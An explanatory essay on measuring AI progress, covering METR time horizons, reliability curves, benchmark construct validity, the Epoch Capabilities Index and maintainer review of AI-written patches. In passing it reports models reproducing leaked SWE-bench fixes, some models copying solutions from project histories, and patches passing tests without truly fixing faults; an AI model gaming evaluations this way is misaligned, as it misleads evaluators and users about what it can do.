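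A stronger claim of acceleration is that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the results on METR's January suite and found that they fit equally well. One curve, steady exponential growth, had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Another, on which growth speeds up indefinitely, led to a very different forecast. Moss uses a horizon of 125 years as a stand-in for the fully automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. On average, the steady curve reaches it in July 2032 and the accelerating one in December 2029.

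When Moss added the older models, the trend bent visibly around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, and a single smooth curve fit it poorly. This favours a shift to a faster pace, but there is less evidence that the pace is still increasing. For models released since 2024, METR's January suite gave a doubling time of 89 days, while the figure reported in November was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and periods, but if the doubling time were still shrinking, the November figure should have been lower.

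### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has applied the same method outside software. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking through windows and menus are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by about two years. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

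The method fails in some fields because human time does not predict what an AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time and AI success had little correlation in video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Kwa does not know why, since the price ought to reflect the hours a job takes.

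In the formula for METR's curve, the slope *b* is close to zero when human time predicts success poorly. If a model that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks improves to 55%, its horizon rises from 60 minutes to 76 with *b* = 0.86, but to more than seven hours with *b* = 0.1. A horizon calculated with a slope near zero is therefore a very poor measure of how good the model is.

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, argues in a comment at Transformer, an online publication about AI, that similar growth in other fields doesn't confirm the software trend. He says that many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, that their tasks are no more realistic, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, agreement between them is weak support for the trend. The objection is stronger against extending the trend to work in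 general than against the software trend itself, for which METR at least keeps most of its tasks private.

All of these tests have checkable answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model fails such a task at every length, there is no length at which it succeeds half the time, so a 50% horizon can't be plotted.

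### From 50% to high reliability

Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a time horizon at one success rate into a time horizon at another. He started by asking why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice.

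Ord's answer is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing at any of them ruins the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. In the simplest version, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional *h*, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

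P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Rearranging this gives the horizon for a success rate *p*:

t(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32*h*, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*, about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer. METR's human testers did not follow the curve. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

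Nine months later Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than Ord had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. On this curve, the horizon for a success rate of p is h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k), where h is the 50% horizon.

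Here is what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic (*b* = 0.86) | Weibull (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 75 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 second |

The curves' 80% horizons differ by about a factor of two, and their 99% horizons by a factor of 17. The data do not settle which curve is right. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. Ord puts the gap between these two curves at a factor of 20 for the 99% horizon and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The choice of curve matters much less for success rates near the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical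 Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves fitted to results on a set of mathematics problems ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

Hamilton also objects that the logistic curve makes the failure rate approach zero on very short tasks, when even the best systems still make some random errors. If an agent fails 2% of the time however easy the task is, it has no 99% horizon. Random errors on easy tasks distort METR's other figures too, because the curve has only two parameters and a few such failures make it shallower along its whole length. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

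Even 80% horizons are in dispute. METR originally estimated about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Moss calculated 0.8 minutes after accounting for the wide variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects most of this variation, because METR fits it to all the tasks at each length. Barry's model put the 80% horizons of recent systems at about twice METR's estimates. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

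These gaps matter less for forecasting than their size suggests if horizons at every success rate double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, which is consistent with this, but nobody has a comparable figure for 99%. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon with a constant failure rate, 28 months after on the logistic curve and 37 months after on the Weibull.

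A 50% horizon can therefore rule out high reliability at some task lengths, but it cannot show where an agent reaches it. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, all three curves predict failure on between 4% and 12% of one-hour tasks, so an employer who needs 99% reliability should not expect it at that length. METR would have to test directly whether the agent reaches 99% on 15-minute tasks or only on tasks shorter than a minute. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole suite contained in January. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

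## What a benchmark score does and does not measure

Even a perfectly measured score or time horizon describes performance on one set of tasks. People usually want to know about a broader ability, such as whether a model can program or give legal advice. When Narayanan and Kapoor complain that benchmarks have poor construct validity, they are objecting to inferring that ability from performance on the tasks.

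The term "construct validity" comes from psychology. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced it in the early 1950s while working out what researchers should check before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that we assume people have and that we expect their test results to reflect. Nobody can observe the attribute directly, so there is no single outcome to check the test against.

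Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is all that matters. If the tester claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then needs more evidence. For example, scores should rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and correlate only weakly with the student's career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expected relations a nomological network. A test is valid to the extent that its results fit the network, so validity comes in degrees.

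People often confuse three questions about AI benchmarks: whether the tasks are a fair sample of what the skill involves, whether scores predict outcomes that people care about, and whether results carry over to settings with different tools, instructions and working conditions. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer may have no interest in whether workers can arrange blocks but still use a block test because the scores predict something useful. By contrast, a coding benchmark made of real bugs covers bug-fixing well, but a model that can fix a clearly described bug may still struggle in a company where nobody has worked out what is wrong.

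### The bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an Illinois Tech article, put the previous model, GPT-3.5, at the 10th percentile.

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median was about 264 points out of 400 in the Illinois February sitting and 282 in July. GPT-4 had scored 298. Martínez estimated its percentile again for three more suitable comparison groups:

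| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the testers had graded its essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected the lower percentile.

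Developers have long since replaced GPT-4, and its percentile is no guide to current models' abilities. The example is still useful because even a correct percentile would not have settled whether the model could practise law. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and much of it is multiple choice, unlike a lawyer's work. Human candidates also sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that Martínez compares its situation to an open-book exam.

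A person who passes the exam has usually spent years studying law, and can probably also read a long file or notice when a client has left something out. The exam doesn't test these abilities, but in people they tend to come with the ones it does test. We can't assume they come together in a language model, so even if the exam predicted well which people would make competent lawyers, that record would not carry over to models. GPT-4's result was sound evidence that it knew a lot of law and could apply it to short written problems, which GPT-3.5 did much less well.

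### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) catalogues weaknesses in benchmarks written for language models, as opposed to tests written for people, such as the bar exam. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts then picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. The team reviewed 46 of the papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

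Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% drew all their questions from whatever datasets were easily available. Four in five scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

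A benchmark can be valid for one conclusion and not for another, so calling it simply "valid" or "invalid" is rarely helpful. For example, many benchmarks reuse the AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators are not allowed. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but it becomes misleading when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

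The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, stops at 2024, and judges benchmarks mainly by what their authors wrote about them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the scores instead. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. If the benchmarks are labelled correctly, two reasoning tests should rank the models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree less closely with those from a test of something else.

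Scores on the reasoning tests correlated with scores on knowledge tests about as strongly as they did with each other, so they give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. The models' ranking on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might choose John because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and we can't tell which from its accuracy score. The same problem arises with anxiety and ambition in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

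Some labels were accurate. Researchers designed over-refusal tests to identify models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal tests cannot detect. As intended, models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. But Desai and colleagues included only tests that need a single reply, so their results do not show whether the labels on agent benchmarks are more accurate.

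### How scores come apart from skill

A score can stall while the skill keeps improving, and it can also rise more than the skill does. The best-known cause of such inflated scores is leaked test items. SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, has 500 problems from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about these problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes of a later version of the software, which described a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task never mentioned.

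Training toward a test can inflate scores even when no test questions leak. Cronbach and Meehl cite an old view that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only their scores. Bean and colleagues explain that even honest AI developers can inflate their scores, because they keep the methods that do better on a popular benchmark and so gradually fit their methods to it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others. If so, these models are further behind the best closed ones than their scores suggest.

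Benchmark scores can hide progress as they approach the maximum. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Near the top of the scale, a large improvement adds few points. Going from 98% to 99% doubles a model's odds of success, as does going from 50% to 67%. Faulty questions can also lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. OpenAI had experienced engineers check 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59% of them. Those 82 problems are part of a benchmark of 500, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but with so little room left, this slow rise was poor evidence that progress in coding had slowed.

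OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

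Many of these faults arise because a machine has to do the grading. The hidden tests for one SWE-bench Verified problem required a function name that the description never gave, so they rejected working solutions that used any other name. Choosing tasks with one clearly checkable answer can avoid this problem, but it leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgment. Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on, since the program that grades the answers can supply the training signal. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest on the kind of task common in benchmarks, so rising scores probably overstate its improvement on other work.

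A single benchmark is weak evidence about a discontinuity in capability, because leaked answers can cause a sudden rise in scores and broken questions can cause a plateau.

### The argument from correlated scores

Different benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, which is a good argument for trusting them. If leaks and the oddities of particular tests drove the scores, the rankings should differ. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks' rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, the figure was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same subject.

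Principal component analysis can also be used to look for a common element. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this first component captures about half the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that the usual way of reporting scores makes the benchmarks look less closely related than they are.

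Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the factor behind this is called *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. The hope for AI is that a shared ability would also help with tasks that no benchmark covers, including most paid work. If so, a rise in the common factor would be an early sign of broad improvement, even if each test has faults.

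### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is estimated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this common pattern into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* like this:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Take two imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 3 and difficulties of 2 and 3:

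| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 82% |

Between the last two rows, the score rises by 32 points on the harder benchmark but by only 4 on the easier one, because it is nearly saturated.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible pairings. Even with these gaps, an old model tested only on an easier benchmark can be put on the same scale as a new model tested only on a harder one, because the scores of models tested on both show how far apart the two benchmarks are.

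The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI currently sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore represent the same progress.

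The index predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Most of METR's tasks are private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the match. The index also provides some evidence that capability has started improving faster. When Ho and colleagues let the trend line for the leading models bend once, it bent in April 2024, close to the date of the bend in METR's data, and the rate of improvement nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is not strong evidence alone, because the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

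The index does not include speed or price, although both affect whether anyone would use a model. Its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism, and may use different set-ups from those in real products. Because the index gives each model a single number, two models with similar scores may not be equally good at a given kind of work. Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI found a small second component, which it named "Claudiness", that distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. It now publishes separate indexes for software, mathematics and cybersecurity.

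### Whether a shared factor answers the objection

Benchmarks agree partly because later models are better at nearly everything. Almost any two tests will rank models similarly if the models range from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks. The correlations are still informative, but broad improvement over the years need not come from one underlying ability.

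Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The essay treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked hard on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

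The deep and contingent worlds differ on tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In the deep world, a jump in the index would suggest that models will improve at most kinds of work. In the contingent world, it would suggest improvement only where developers had spent money and found suitable training data. That improvement could still be fast and cover a great deal of work, because the leading developers have a lot of money. Outsiders could write a benchmark for an unusual skill and check whether its scores follow the common factor, but they don't know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which skills are unusual.

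The shared factor may also include some test-taking skill. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the general problem in 1955 with an imagined psychologist who finds one large factor behind tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test with wooden blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turns out to depend heavily on the same factor. The factor was real, but the psychologist had misunderstood it, and only a different kind of test revealed the mistake.

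Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the kind of statistics used in the ECI "merely relocates the issue to construct validity", because a measure of how well models answer test questions is still not a measure of the ability people care about. Lewis also notes that benchmark designers aim their tests at the current generation of models, so the trend in the index partly depends on their choices. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower or wider range of ability than older ones, the formula can correct for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. The apparent acceleration of 2024, in both the ECI and METR's horizons, might then be a shared artefact of the two measures. The order of the models is much more reliable, as their index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their plain ranks. The index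 is therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is, or of whether progress has sped up.

The correlations contradict the claim that benchmark scores reflect only leaks and quirks, and make it more plausible that the tests measure something broad. They cannot show that the scores predict useful work or carry over to ordinary workplaces, because the index contains only test results and METR's horizons also come from tests.

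Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show how people can come to trust a measure more. At first, people had reason to believe a thermometer only because it agreed with their sense of touch. They came to trust it over touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted other regularities, such as the melting points of materials and the pressure of gases. For people to have similar trust in the ECI as a measure of useful ability, its scores would have to predict results outside the tests, such as whether software maintainers accept a model's code.

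## Passing automatic checks versus producing acceptable work

Software is a good field for such a check because open-source projects already have maintainers who judge whether code is good enough. Anyone can propose a change to the code, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests instead of a maintainer to judge patches.

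Tests check how a program behaves when it runs. A maintainer also wants readable code that follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and its own tests, though the request for the change may not mention any of this. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the work is usable as a whole. METR has compared holistic and automatic scoring of code in two studies.

### Code that works but is not ready

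METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 requests for changes to two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' own contributors had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, and 1.3 hours on average. METR did not show the agent the tests that the human author had written, and it excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

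The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 requests and asked whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed the tests. These are the problems they found:

| Problem | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
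|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Apart from the core function, the patches that passed were not obviously better than those that failed, though four patches are too few to conclude much from.

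One request was for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, but it was wordier than the human version, made unnecessary checks and did not use a counting function that the project already had. Another request was for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version also returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify which was right and no test covered it, but a regular contributor would probably have known.

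METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get a patch ready to merge if it had passed the tests, and 42 minutes across all 15 patches. The original work had taken 1.3 hours, so a patch that passed still left about a third of the work to do, not counting the time needed to read it. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

The requests were not unusually hard for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, and its 38% success rate on requests that averaged 1.3 hours is about what that horizon would suggest for its programming. But the agent's work fell short on nearly everything the tests did not cover.

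Both projects have hundreds of contributors and very strict standards, so the same code might have been good enough for a smaller project. METR also used a simple scaffold, and thinks that a better one, or instructions written for each project, could have narrowed the gap. In its summary on the forum LessWrong, METR warns against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

### What maintainers would merge

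The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), was larger and used real maintainers as reviewers. METR paid four of them to review 296 patches written by AI. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

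The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but without the project's automatic checks and without marking a patch down for lacking its own tests. The second change favoured the AI, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had often failed on that point in 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections must be due to taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

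After the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the average gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or 40% with the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

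Those rates are calculated as if maintainers would also have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 problems and found one exception. That is surprisingly few, given how many faulty tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark. Both findings could be right, because a patch that fails only because a test is faulty may still be too untidy to merge.

METR also tried a looser standard, in case the maintainers were rejecting good work over minor problems. It counted a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

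Bad style was only part of the problem. Some patches broke other parts of the program, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the reported fault. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were for code quality alone, whereas the older model more often failed the tests. Counting only accepted patches would therefore miss most of the progress between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

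METR does not claim that the models could not write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their patches after a maintainer comments, so the study compares the models' first drafts with the 68% rate for finished human work. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

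### What the gap does to the trend

Whether acceptance rates rise as fast as test scores matters more for the question of discontinuity than the size of the gap between them at any one time. METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but regards this as weak evidence. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

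Even if the 9.6 points are real, they don't mean that the models' working code was becoming less acceptable. Between mid-2024 and September 2025, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 out of 95 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, or about 27 percentage points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, roughly the adjusted average, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 11 points more slowly than the test scores. METR's figure is slightly smaller, so its results fit a constant share quite well.

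If people accepted the same share of passing work at every task length, time horizons would be much shorter but would double just as fast. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the slope of 0.86 used earlier passes the automatic checks 86% of the time on tasks of about 1.9 hours. If people accept 58% of the work that passes, about half of all its work on those tasks is acceptable. Its horizon for acceptable work is then about an eighth of its horizon for passing the checks. That gap is three doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, acceptable work would trail by about 11 months.

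The model in this example has no 80% horizon for acceptable work, because people would accept only 58% of its results even on tasks so easy that it always passes the checks. An employer who wanted reliable work without supervision would have to wait for that share to rise, regardless of how long a task the model could complete.

The share of passing work that maintainers accept probably also depends on the length of the task, since a bigger change gives a reviewer more to object to. The human versions of the patches in the 2026 study changed about 17 lines on average. In the 2025 study, where METR's staff found nothing they could merge, the human versions averaged over 500 lines. The studies used different models and standards, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if maintainers accept a smaller share of longer work, the horizon for acceptable work would double more slowly than METR's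 chart shows.

### Context and messiness

Some of the maintainers' objections come from the agent's ignorance of the project. METR's time horizons have a related limitation, because the human times come from newcomers to each project. Maintainers would often correct a new contractor's first patch too, but the contractor would remember the corrections next month, while an agent has to get the project's unwritten rules from its instructions, stored notes or the code itself.

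METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite. According to a reader's notes on the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks by messiness and found similar doubling trends in both groups.

That is some of the better evidence that agents are behind on messy work but improving at it just as quickly. However, it covers only mildly messy tasks. Even the messiest tasks in the suite had to be scorable by a program, which excludes work whose quality only a person can judge.

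### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test some of that work. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A scoring program would not help with mistakes like these, because deciding what to score was part of the task.

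The judgment tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues relate to AI research. METR itself designs evaluations, so the staff who scored the models' designs might also have used them, but they found none useful. Yet Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

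The two statements can both be true if the models' designs improved enough to earn a better rating but none was good enough to use. Faisal reads the results this way and reports that no design was good enough for METR to use in its research. Neither article gives METR's bar or the number of designs its staff scored. The statements would be hard to reconcile if meeting the bar meant that METR would actually use the design. The safest reading is that the models improved noticeably over the year but had still not produced an evaluation that METR wanted.

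Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring an argument takes far less work than designing an evaluation, so task length alone does not explain the weakness on judgment tasks. A model that can finish a week of programming may still be worse than a person at judging whether a short argument is good.

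The judgment tasks are few, according to Faisal, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The result would be expected under Kapoor's framework, but it is also compatible with the opposing view, which does not require AI to improve at everything at once.

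### A lasting gap or a lag

People who expect the gap to last argue from how developers train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits checkable tasks but is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where results may take months and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good. If training depends on fast and clear feedback, models could keep improving quickly on checkable tasks and much more slowly on the rest.

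The alternative is that judgment and polish improve at a similar rate but from a lower starting point. In the 2025 study, METR saw agents make decent though incomplete progress on documentation, testing and other goals that the automatic tests did not measure. METR suggested that language models might be able to grade such work well enough to train other models on it. If they can, developers would no longer need a program that checks for the right answer. Models have judged philosophical arguments poorly, which is a reason for doubt, but checking whether a patch has proper documentation is much easier.

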